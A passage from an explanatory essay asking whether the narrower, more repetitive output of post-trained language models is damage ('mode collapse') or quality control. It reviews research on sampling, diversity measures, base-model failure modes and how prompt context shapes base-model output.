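# Narrower output from AI assistants as quality control

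## The argument and the terms it uses

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have gone through two rounds of training. In the first, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of documents. The result is a *base model*. In the second, called *post-training*, the model learns to imitate good answers, to produce answers that people prefer, or to solve tasks whose results a program can check. The result is a *tuned model*. Tuned models follow instructions far better than base models do, but they are also more repetitive, giving much the same answer when the same request is sent many times. Many researchers treat this loss of variety as damage and call it *mode collapse*, where the "mode" is the most likely output. Others think it is mostly quality control. They argue that much of the lost variety was text nobody wanted, so an assistant that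 no longer produces it is working as it should.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, give a small example of the narrower output in dispute. They asked several versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, for four-line poems on everyday topics, and printed five poems about coffee from each version. The base model's five poems have little in common beyond their subject. One is about adenosine, receptors and synapses, another puts a drop of poison in the cup and ends on unrequited love, and a third could be copy for a coffee brand. The five poems from Llama-Instruct, Meta's own tuned version, all contain the words "lifting fog". Three open with "Rich aroma fills the air", and the other two share a different opening line.

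The comparison makes the base model look better than it is in one respect. West and Potts kept generating until they had enough four-line poems, and they discarded the rest. The quality-control argument is largely about the base model's discarded text, which readers never saw.

Narrow output is not limited to poems. When West and Potts asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, Llama-Instruct gave 7 most of the time, while the base model came much closer to an even spread. Later papers describe similar repetition. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, a 2026 paper on low diversity in model-written stories, takes its title from a recurring character and setting. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model gave the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs of the same prompt.

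### Base models and sampling

A base model continues documents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes its training as predicting what comes next after the opening of a book, a news article, a piece of code or a forum conversation. A request typed into such a model is the opening of another document, and the most likely continuation may not be an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3, a base model, continued with three more story assignments. InstructGPT, the tuned model that the paper introduced, wrote the story. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate the point but did not select among the outputs. GPT-3's continuation would make sense in a workbook,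 where one writing exercise often follows another.

The variety comes from randomness in how a model produces text. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probabilities of all possible responses to one prompt make up the model's *output distribution*, and each response a user sees is one *sample* from it. *Output diversity* is how much responses to the same prompt differ, whether in wording (*lexical* diversity) or in meaning (*semantic* diversity).

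A setting called *temperature* changes the odds before each draw. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ the software draws it with probability

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$, the probabilities don't change. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%.

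Raising the temperature did not fully restore the lost variety when West and Potts tried it on the random-number task with the smaller Llama models. They raised each tuned model's temperature until its next token was at least as uncertain as the base model's, but its numbers were still further from an even spread than the base model's. Much of the added randomness went into outputs that were not valid answers. A higher temperature raises the odds of every unlikely token, sensible or not, so it does not make a tuned model behave like a base model.

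### What post-training does

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is training by imitation. The model still predicts the next token, but the documents are now requests paired with good responses. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote many of the responses for a set covering about 13,000 prompts. More recent sets are much larger, and other models often write them. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows the open model Olmo 3 through its training. One version learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions from just two "teacher" models.

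Preference training starts from comparisons. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare several responses to a prompt, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The usual objective has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

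Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the output distribution being trained, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the distribution at the start of training. The KL term measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains directly on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one.

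*Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards* uses a test instead of human preferences. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks whether the final answer is right or the code runs, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Current models usually go through a combination of these methods. Both main versions of Olmo 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

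### Measuring diversity

Counting words is the oldest approach. Researchers divide the number of distinct word sequences in a set of responses, say those of one to five words, by the total number of such sequences. The count is easy to compute and interpret, but it measures only wording, which can mislead badly. On prompts for short stories, Karouzos and colleagues found that a length-corrected version of the count rose from 0.23 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 for a tuned one. The tuned model used a richer vocabulary, but its stories were much alike.

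A measure based on *sentence embeddings* revealed this. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie in similar directions, and the measure is the average distance between all pairs of responses. On the story prompts, it fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues also used it to work out which stage of training narrowed the output. Across 15 tasks, the Olmo 3 version with two teachers lost 62% of the base model's semantic diversity during SFT and only 4% more during DPO. A version with broader training data stood 38% below the base model after SFT and lost another 23% during DPO. Both finished with little more than a third of the original diversity, which makes it hard to attribute the narrowing to any one method.

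An average distance has no natural unit, and some of it reflects tone or length, which a user may not care about. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) instead counts clusters of equivalent answers. Two responses count as different only if someone who had read one would probably benefit from reading the other, so the same plot with new character names does not count. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with their labels on 79% of the remaining 100, so any single count contains some error. Across ten samples per prompt at temperature 1, two leading models of the time, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave averages of 2.88 and 1.76 different answers.

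Whether a low count is bad depends on the question. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Liu's earlier finding that, after post-training, 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA produced a single cluster of answers. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. There is no reason to want a second cluster if the first is the right answer, but if it is the misconception, every user gets it.

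The *Vendi score*, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrows an idea from ecology. Ecologists describe a forest by its effective number of species, which is lower than the plain count when one species dominates. For $n$ responses, the score starts from a table $K$ of similarities between every pair, running from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which add up to 1, then

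$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

Ten identical poems have a Vendi score of 1, and ten completely different poems have a score of 10. If nine are identical and the tenth is completely different, a count of clusters gives 2, but the Vendi score is about 1.4 because a poem picked at random will nearly always be the same one. Scores of this kind can also be compared as ratios, so a set that scores 4 is twice as diverse as one that scores 2. Many newer measures have the same form, and *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) groups several of them as effective numbers of distinct items.

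None of the four measures accounts for quality. Ten unrelated pieces of spam would get close to the maximum Vendi score, so Friedman and Dieng advise pairing it with a separate measure of quality. *NoveltyBench* adds a second, combined score that weighs each answer's quality and gives no credit for repeats. The smallest Llama model tested produced 6.74 different answers in ten, more than twice as many as GPT-4o, but had a lower combined score (2.81 to 3.27). Greater variety does not always mean lower quality, though. A small Gemma model had both high variety (5.66) and the best combined score of all twenty models (4.63), although the quality ratings came from a reward model that was itself built on Gemma.

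### Four premises and a conclusion

Two results from Karouzos and colleagues bring the disagreement to a point. On the story prompts, the Vendi score for 16 samples fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the tuned ones. In head-to-head comparisons on the same prompts, a judge model preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. One could report the first number as a collapse and the second as a triumph. The quality-control argument treats them as two views of one event. Set out in full, it runs:

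1. Much of a base model's variety is text that no user wants.
2. Post-training removes mostly that text.
3. An assistant should give the best response it can to each request.
4. Whatever else disappears is worth little.

Therefore the narrowing is a success and not a defect.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims that experiments can test, at least for particular models and tasks. Premises 3 and 4 concern what an assistant is for and what variety is worth, so measurement can inform them but not settle them. If post-training turns out to remove a lot of good text along with the bad, premise 2 becomes weaker and the argument depends more on premise 4.

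Premise 1 refers to outputs such as GPT-3's list of writing exercises and the ones West and Potts discarded because they were not four-line poems. Critics reply that a bare request is an unfair test of a base model because, as Marks and colleagues note, a prompt laid out as a dialogue yields a rudimentary assistant without any post-training.

The stated purpose of post-training supports premise 2, since developers reward helpful and accurate responses and penalise inaccurate or harmful ones. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) also give it some direct support in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, where they attribute most of the apparent loss to quality control and to longer answers that combine several points in one response. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the main reply in *Verbalized Sampling*. They found that raters favour familiar text even among equally correct answers, a *typicality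 bias* that trains a model to drop good but unusual responses as well as bad ones.

The case for premise 3 rests on how people use assistants. Somebody who asks for the product of 347 and 28 wants the right number, and most users read only one response, so variation across samples they never see doesn't help them. But some requests have no single best response. In four poetry contests that West and Potts ran with human judges, a base-model poem won every time for originality and a tuned-model poem won every time for pleasantness.

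Premise 4 is plausible wherever the acceptable answers are about equally good, because a user who gets the most common one loses nothing by missing the others. One objection is that variety among good answers is itself useful, even in mathematics. Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions of Olmo 3 that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers raised the score by 15 points for the version with more varied correct solutions and by 7 points for the other.

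## What base model samples contain

According to Premise 1, much of a base model's variety is text that no user wants. This includes *repetition loops*, in which the model writes the same phrase over and over. In *loss of coherence*, a text starts well but gradually drifts into rewording or nonsense. *Off-task text* makes sense but doesn't do what the prompt asked. *Early stopping* leaves an empty or unfinished reply. A *confident wrong answer* looks like a good answer but is false. Some samples are also toxic, which raises separate questions about rare harms.

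Only some of these failures add to variety. Ten invented answers to one prompt usually differ, so a diversity measure may count them as ten different answers. Empty replies are identical, so ending a reply before writing anything can lower the diversity score. The premise therefore depends on which failures are common as well as how often a model fails.

### Loops and drift

*Decoding* is the method that turns a model's probabilities into text. *Greedy decoding* takes the most likely token at every step. *Beam search* keeps several partial texts at once and looks for the one with the highest total probability. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, showed that both work badly for open-ended writing. They had GPT-2 Large, a base model that OpenAI released in 2019, continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. Repetition occurred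 in 73.66% of the continuations from greedy decoding, 28.94% of those from beam search with 16 partial texts, and 0.28% of human-written texts.

Repetition loops reinforce themselves because each time a phrase occurs, the model gives it a higher probability of occurring again. Holtzman and colleagues found this for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. Greedy decoding rarely escapes a loop because it never picks an unlikely token. Human writing regularly includes words to which the model assigns a fairly low probability. The researchers guess that people avoid stating the obvious, so the most probable text is not typical of what people write.

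Maximising probability can also make a model stop early. Every extra token multiplies the probability of a text by a number below one, so a very short text can be more probable than every long one. When the researchers widened the beam search to 64 or more partial texts, GPT-2 ended the text straight after the prompt.

When its text was sampled at random from the full distribution, GPT-2 Large looped in only 0.22% of cases, but the text was often incoherent and barely related to the prompt. At each step, tens of thousands of tokens have tiny probabilities, and one of them is picked too often. The risk grows with length: if one token in a hundred were a bad draw, about 87% of 200-token texts would contain at least one, since $1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$. The model also continues from its own bad tokens, so one odd word can pull the next few sentences off course.

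Holtzman and colleagues proposed *nucleus sampling*, also called top-p sampling, which drops the unlikely tokens before each draw. For a chosen threshold $p$, the software keeps the smallest set of tokens $V^{(p)}$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{x \in V^{(p)}} P(x \mid x_{1:i-1}) \ge p,$$

where $x_{1:i-1}$ is the text so far, and then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. With three tokens at 60%, 30% and 10%, a threshold of 0.9 removes the last one and raises the others to about 67% and 33%. The size of the set adapts to the context. One token may be enough where the next word is nearly certain, and hundreds may stay where many words would fit. An older method, *top-k* sampling, always keeps the same number.

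With nucleus sampling at a threshold of 0.95, GPT-2 Large looped in 0.36% of cases, close to the human rate. The researchers also compared *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. Nucleus sampling scored 13.13, close to the 12.38 for human text, while sampling from the full distribution scored 22.73 and greedy decoding scored 1.50.

A later proof helps explain why cutting low-probability tokens works. A language model normally gives every token some probability, even one that could never come next. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token could occur, though some may still be poor choices.

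GPT-2's full distribution contained a lot of bad text, consistent with premise 1, but a small change to decoding removed much of it without any post-training. A comparison that samples a base model with no cut-off will therefore overstate the effect of post-training, because a much simpler method can do some of the same clean-up.

### From loops to false facts

Stopping a model from repeating itself does not make its statements true. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) treats repetition, degenerate text and invented facts as *fallback behaviors*, which a model produces when it has run out of learned facts. The researchers wrote 95 questions, each with a short list of correct answers, and gave each one to the models as the start of a list of 25 answers. One prompt began a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. The researchers then labelled every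 item as correct, invented or repeated.

Pythia-12B, an open base model, nearly always began with the correct answers it could recall, then invented answers, then repeated earlier items. This pattern held for all the models and datasets in the study, and in each case randomly ordered items would produce it with a probability below $10^{-8}$. A similar order appeared across models, with small models soon repeating themselves and larger models and those with more training inventing more.

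The clearest examples of confident wrong answers came from prompts about people who do not exist. One prompt introduced a list of 25 manga by Haru Tanemura, a name the researchers had made up. The Pythia models never declined such prompts. Invented items accounted for about 15% of the lists from models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% of those from larger ones.

The prompt is partly responsible for this, since a document that announces 25 manga will normally go on to list some. But Ivgi and colleagues saw the same trends after they removed the number from their trivia prompts. They also showed the base models three examples in which a list ended and a new one began. The Llama models then often stopped and changed the subject, but the share of invented items still rose with model size.

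The samples lost coherence gradually. The researchers divided the number of distinct tokens in a text by its length. This ratio was almost always above 0.6 for Wikipedia text of up to 512 tokens, but it fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens for the weaker models. In a biography of the actress Elsa Pataky, a model first listed her shows again in slightly different words and later began repeating whole sequences exactly.

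Most of these experiments used greedy decoding, which encourages repetition. Raising the temperature for Pythia-12B reduced repetition but produced more invented facts and fewer correct ones. Invented facts are harder to spot than loops, and they make samples look more varied. This supports premise 1, at least for questions at the edge of a model's knowledge.

The same study complicates premise 2. Instruction-tuned versions of the models repeated themselves less than the base versions but invented more. They were also more likely to end the list early, which helps, but post-training partly replaced repetition with invention, which is a less obvious failure.

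### Completion traps

A base model continues a prompt as a document, which often causes both off-task text and early stopping. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, call the results "completion traps". One of their prompts asked for an original solution to the problems of Clara, a pre-med student with a part-time job and a heavy course load. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote one line about how to entice donors and stopped at a colon. Llama-3.1-8B produced a question about how Clara could decide what to do, which only restates the problem. Google's Gemma-3-12B added a note for students: "There will be partial credit for good ideas that might just work".

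All three continuations are fluent, and the last would suit an exam paper, but none helps someone who wants a solution. They differ in meaning, so they would still count as variety under a measure of semantic diversity.

Base models were especially likely to stop early on coding prompts. When a prompt ended with the mark that closes a block of code, they often returned nothing. Cheng and colleagues think the models treated the mark as the end of a document, and deleted it before running their tests. Because deleting the mark removes the failure, the empty outputs are weak evidence about what the models can write.

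A base model can also go on for too long. In the same experiments, between 0.05% and 4.3% of base-model outputs reached the 4,000-token limit without ending, depending on the model and task, compared with at most 0.12% for the tuned versions. Longer base-model outputs also tended to be more predictable per token, which is consistent with the text becoming more redundant as it goes on. On coding tasks, for example, the correlation between length and average uncertainty per token was −0.41 for the base version of Qwen3-8B and 0.61 for the tuned one.

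Tuned models also go off task when the form of a request doesn't suit them. In the same study, tuned models given an unfinished sentence to continue often commented on the scene or asked what the user wanted. A similar problem occurs in programming, when a model has to fill a gap in existing code. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, compared base and tuned versions of two families of code models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. The tuned versions were better at following written instructions, but the base versions were better at filling gaps. In one case the tuned model added unrequested conditional branches, and the code failed to run. Some apparent base-model failures are therefore mismatches between the model and the form of the request.

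### How often each failure occurs

Examples of these failures are much easier to find than counts of them. Cheng and colleagues describe completion traps as frequent on story prompts but don't give a rate. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) comes closer to a full breakdown, sorting failures on questions with numeric answers into wrong numbers, extra text, invented steps, refusals and incomplete output. With greedy decoding, nearly all the failures of OLMoE-7B, which the paper classes as a base model, were extra text. All the failures of Qwen2.5-3B, a tuned model, were wrong numbers in the right format.

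The contrast fits premise 1, but it may be weaker support than it appears. The figures are shares of each model's failures, so they don't show how often either model failed. The two models also come from different developers, so post-training may not explain all of the difference. Mixtral-8x7B, also a tuned model, had mixed results, with about 57% wrong numbers, 12 to 17% extra text and 22% invented steps. Extra text is also a mild fault, since a user who gets the right number followed by an unwanted explanation loses very little.

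A much larger count of repetition loops comes from *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026), based on 256,000 samples from sixteen open models. Kwon and Zou used 36 openings with no topic, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down.", and left out the formatting that normally marks user and assistant turns. The models had all been through post-training, so the study shows what tuned models write without the usual conversational format, not what base models write.

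Most of the text was coherent. The samples covered more than a hundred well-populated subject categories, from archaeology to cooking. Samples from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open models, were mainly about programming and mathematics, while Llama's tended towards literature. Kwon and Zou counted a sample as degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters appeared at least five times in a row and the repeats filled at least 5% of the output. By that test, 6.8% of the samples were degenerate, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek's models to 10.3% for Qwen's. One GPT-OSS sample repeatedly thanked a user, though there was none, and wished them "a fantastic day".

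More than 96% of the loops continued until the output reached its token limit. They tended to start late, after an average of about 3,000 characters for DeepSeek's models and almost 7,000 for GPT-OSS, so a study that stops its samples after a sentence or two would miss nearly all of them. The test detects only exact repetition, so it doesn't flag text that drifts off its subject or states something false.

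### Evidence that the variety is meaningful

The main opposing evidence comes from short factual answers. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 TruthfulQA questions, sampling ten answers to each at temperature 1. The base model's ten answers to a question fell into 9.26 clusters on average, and the tuned model's into 3.58. All ten answers fell into one cluster on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the tuned model. Liu inspected the base model's answers, described them as "factually meaningful" rather than random text, and concluded that post-training suppresses real diversity in what the model knows.

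If that is right, premise 1 fails for this task. But the judgement is based on reading the answers, without a quality score. Answers can also be meaningful but wrong, and TruthfulQA's questions are designed to attract wrong answers. Ten sensible answers could each state a different misconception, which would not be useful variety.

The clusters themselves say little about meaning. Liu broke each answer into pairs of neighbouring characters and measured how far two answers overlap with the Jaccard index,

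$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of pairs in the two answers. Answers with an index of at least 0.4 went into the same cluster, and chains of similar answers merged into one. Suppose someone asks what happens if you swallow a watermelon seed. "Nothing happens" and "It's harmless" share only 2 of their 24 distinct character pairs, an index of about 0.08, so they would count as two different answers.

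Liu found that on 322 of the full set of 790 questions, a tuned model's answers formed several clusters by spelling but only one by meaning. Length also greatly affects the count, because longer answers have more room to differ in wording. On 50 questions, the tuned Qwen3-14B averaged 3.02 clusters when answers could run to 40 tokens and 8.30 when they could run to 200. Ten samples can form at most ten clusters, so most of the gap in cluster counts between the tuned and base models had disappeared at the longer setting. The tuned model still gave a single cluster on 8% of the questions, compared with roughly none for the base model.

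Qwen3-14B is also an extreme case. By the same measure, a model built on Llama-3.1-8B went from 9.46 clusters to 9.31 over its whole post-training, and one built on Mistral-7B went from 9.28 to 8.01. These small changes show that the large drop in Qwen3-14B doesn't generalize to all post-training, though they don't show that the base models' answers were good.

A smaller experiment by Kwon and Zou shows more clearly what the extra variety can look like. They asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time, first with the usual conversational formatting and then without it. With the formatting, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the same models also compared it to mirrors, architects, currency and shadows. The models were tuned and nobody rated the metaphors, so this is only indirect evidence about base models. Still, the metaphors answered the request, so broken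 text alone can't explain the wider range.

### Two limits on any general figure

How much of a base model's variety is bad depends on the decoding method, in newer models as well as in GPT-2. Cheng and colleagues estimated a *branching factor*, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, first from the 100 most likely tokens and then from the 5,000 most likely. For sentence completion, the estimate rose from 7.8 to 18.0 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 2.5 to 2.9 for the tuned version. Much of the base model's measured variety came from tokens outside the top 100, where Holtzman and colleagues had found GPT-2's least reliable text. Excluding those tokens makes the base model's output cleaner and the measured loss of diversity after post-training smaller.

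The other limit is that the first round of training, which produces the base model, now often includes more than ordinary documents. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2 describes adding instruction data at that stage and using earlier Qwen models to write some of the training text. Google filtered the training text of Gemma 2 to reduce unsafe content. Models like these may already have some of an assistant's habits, which would leave less for post-training to change.

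That may explain an odd result in Cheng and colleagues' data. On mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B had a branching factor of 1.23 in its base version and 1.16 in its tuned version. On the same problems, the branching factor fell from 5.31 to 1.51 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 4.98 to 1.15 for Gemma-3-12B. Someone who looked only at Qwen would conclude that post-training barely narrows mathematical writing, but in the other two models it appears to remove most of the choice. GPT-2 predates the practice of training on other models' answers, but it is also far weaker than current base models, so its failure rates are probably higher than theirs.

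## How a base model reads one prompt as many kinds of document

Completion traps happen because a bare request doesn't show what kind of document it belongs to. The same sentence could appear in an exam paper, on a forum, in a list of writing exercises or above a finished answer, and a base model's output distribution covers what would follow in each case.

*How language models are trained* (2026), a teaching guide from the University of New Mexico, shows the base version of Ministral-3-8B, an open model from the French company Mistral, continuing the prompt "List three causes of World War I." as a page on a homework-help website. The model wrote that someone called greta r had asked the question in November 2013, added a heading for one answer and an invitation to add another, and named a user who had replied five minutes later. The printed continuation stops there, before giving any cause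 of the war. The temperature was only 0.1, so the website format was not a rare accident of sampling.

Some of the variety in a base model's samples therefore comes from uncertainty about the task rather than variety in the answers. Basic probability theory separates the two.

### A mixture of documents

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a response and $d$ a kind of document. The output distribution is then a weighted average, or *mixture*:

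$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_d p(d \mid x)\, p(y \mid d, x).$$

Here $p(d \mid x)$ is the probability that the prompt comes from a document of kind $d$, and $p(y \mid d, x)$ is the probability of the response in such a document. The formula describes the distribution of responses, but a model doesn't necessarily pick a kind of document before it starts writing.

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) gave this account a theoretical basis in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. To continue a document coherently, a model has to infer hidden properties that hold throughout it. They proved that a model trained on text drawn from an artificial mixture can use the same kind of inference to work out what the examples in a prompt have in common. Real training text is much messier, so the proof supports the account but doesn't establish it for actual models.

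*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and eight equally likely outcomes have three. The entropy of the mixture splits into two terms:

$$H(Y \mid x) = I(Y; D \mid x) + H(Y \mid D, x).$$

The last term is the average uncertainty about the response once the kind of document is known. The *mutual information* $I(Y; D \mid x)$ is how much a response reveals about the kind of document. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu et al., 2023) uses the same split for ambiguous questions. The answer to "Who is the president of this country?" is uncertain partly because the country is unclear, and naming the country removes that part of the uncertainty. A bare prompt is ambiguous in a more basic way, since it may not be a request for an answer at all.

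Take an invented case in which the prompt is "Suggest a name for a bakery." It could come from an advice page that goes on to suggest a name (probability 0.4), a worksheet that goes on to the next exercise (0.3), a forum thread in which someone asks for more details (0.2) or an exam paper with marking instructions (0.1). If every output reveals its kind of document, the mutual information equals the entropy of those four probabilities:

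$$-\sum_d p(d \mid x) \log_2 p(d \mid x) \approx 1.85 \text{ bits}.$$

These 1.85 bits measure uncertainty about the task. They would be the same whether the advice page always suggested one name or chose from thousands, so they don't measure how varied the names are.

Now suppose that each kind of document has eight equally likely continuations. The base model's total entropy is then 4.85 bits, equivalent to about 29 equally likely outputs. A tuned model that always suggested a name, chosen evenly from the same eight, would have an entropy of 3 bits. Its effective number of outputs would be 8 instead of 29, but its names would be as varied as the base model's. They would also be easier to find, because ten samples would contain about six different names on average, compared with about three from the base model.

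Fixing the task can also narrow the output by more than the mutual information. Suppose the advice page has only two likely names, while each of the other documents has 32 likely continuations. The total entropy is 5.25 bits, and it falls to 1 bit once it is certain that the document is the advice page. Removing uncertainty about the task accounts for 1.85 of the 4.25 bits lost, and the other 2.4 bits are lost because the advice page has fewer likely continuations than the other documents.

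The split also depends on what counts as a kind of document. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) define the mixture over speakers, each with particular beliefs, goals and emotions. Two people will often answer the same question differently, and treating each speaker as a separate kind of document would count this real variety in answers as uncertainty about the task. The split helps the quality-control argument only if different kinds of document involve different tasks.

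Kang and colleagues argue that post-training replaces the range of speakers with one consistent voice. They compared how seven pairs of base and tuned models continued the human side of conversations. The base models predicted human text about as well as their own, but the tuned models predicted it much less well, even when instructed to simulate the user. The result shows that some of the base models' breadth matches real differences between people, although an assistant doesn't normally need to imitate its users.

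### Supplying the missing context

If the mixture account is right, adding context should make a base model behave more like an assistant without further training. In the bakery case, the odds that the prompt comes from an advice page are 2 to 3. Suppose three answered requests are placed before the prompt, and each is ten times as likely to appear on an advice page as in the other documents. If the examples count as independent evidence, each one multiplies the odds by ten under Bayes' rule. The odds become 2,000 to 3, and the uncertainty about the task falls from 1.85 bits to about 0.02.

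A web address is a more direct label. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on web pages, putting each site's address above the text for the first 90% of training. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model got 54.7% right with no address in the prompt. It got 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

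Labels of this kind helped a model trained in the ordinary way much less. Its average score over ten tests was 55.7% without a web address in the prompt and 55.8% with an address invented to suit each test. But those prompts already included five solved examples, which may have left little for an address to add. When Gao and colleagues had the models write freely, including Wikipedia's address made even the ordinary model's text less toxic.

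Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested how well base models can answer requests with only context to guide them and no tuning. Their method, URIAL, precedes each new request with about a thousand tokens that describe a helpful and honest assistant and show three answered requests. The answers restate the question, go through detailed points and end with a friendly summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the models' responses to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a simple template that marked where the answer should go and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the 4.47 of Meta's tuned version. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, higher than the 4.44 of its official tuned version.

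Examples in a plainer style, without the description of an assistant, raised Llama-2-7B only to 3.18. These examples already showed that the task was to answer requests, so much of URIAL's gain came from showing what sort of answer to give. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs? (2024)* compared base models using URIAL with their official tuned versions on MT-Bench, a common test of following instructions. Only Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B matched their tuned versions on an opening request, and URIAL did much worse on follow-up requests, perhaps because its examples contain none.

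Lin and colleagues also compared base and tuned models token by token. They had a tuned model write an answer and checked how highly the base model ranked each token, given the same text up to that point. The base model ranked the tuned model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2%. Most of the large disagreements involved stylistic words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and the two models differed more near the start of an answer. The mixture account predicts the early differences, because the opening words reveal the most about what kind of document it is.

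This agreement doesn't mean the base model is equally narrow. Two models can agree on the most likely token even if one gives it a probability of 30% and the other 99%. Lin and colleagues always took the most likely token, so their scores don't measure variety either.

Lake and colleagues did measure variety, as the overlap in words between five responses to the same question, with the following averages for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

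| Questions | Base model | Base model with URIAL | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 open-ended requests | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 434 questions on disputed topics | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

The URIAL prompt, which leaves the model unchanged, produced more than half of the total increase in similarity between responses on the open-ended requests and about a third on the disputed topics. Even the plain prompt marked the question and the place for an answer, so the base model already had some guidance.

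That part of the narrowing can't be damage from post-training. But the figures don't show how much of it came from making the task clear. The URIAL examples share a layout and tone, which could also make valid answers more alike. The prompt also lengthened responses to the open-ended requests from 149 to 261 words, which gave them more chance to share words.

Lake and colleagues then tried to make the base model imitate the tuned one. For each question, they drew five responses from the base model and kept the one closest to a response from the tuned model. With the best prompts, the average overlap between the two was 0.33 on open-ended requests, almost the same as between two responses from the tuned model (0.34). On disputed topics, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. They concluded that post-training captures the useful, assistant-like part of a base model's behaviour without extending it.

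The comparison gave the base model an advantage, because it set the closest of five attempts against an average pair of tuned responses and the best prompts included a summary of the tuned model's own answer. The test shows that the base model can produce answers like the tuned model's when given hints about their content, but not that it would favour those answers as soon as the task was clear.

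### Narrow answers to a settled request

*Mind the Gap (2025)* suggests that post-training does more than settle which task the model is doing. Base models often responded to its story prompts with repetitive text or something other than a story, so the researchers supplied opening lines to keep every model on task. The tuned models' stories were still less diverse than the base models' on every measure, for every model tested. Some of the lost variety was therefore among stories, although the diversity scores don't show whether the missing stories were any good.

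Part of the explanation may be that an assistant's reply is a narrow kind of document. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this by prompting three base models for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The basic prompt introduced a metaphor about the topic and ended with "time is" or its equivalent. Another prompt listed three familiar metaphors before ending at the same point. An assistant-style prompt put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the basic one. The researchers drew 100 samples per topic with each prompt.

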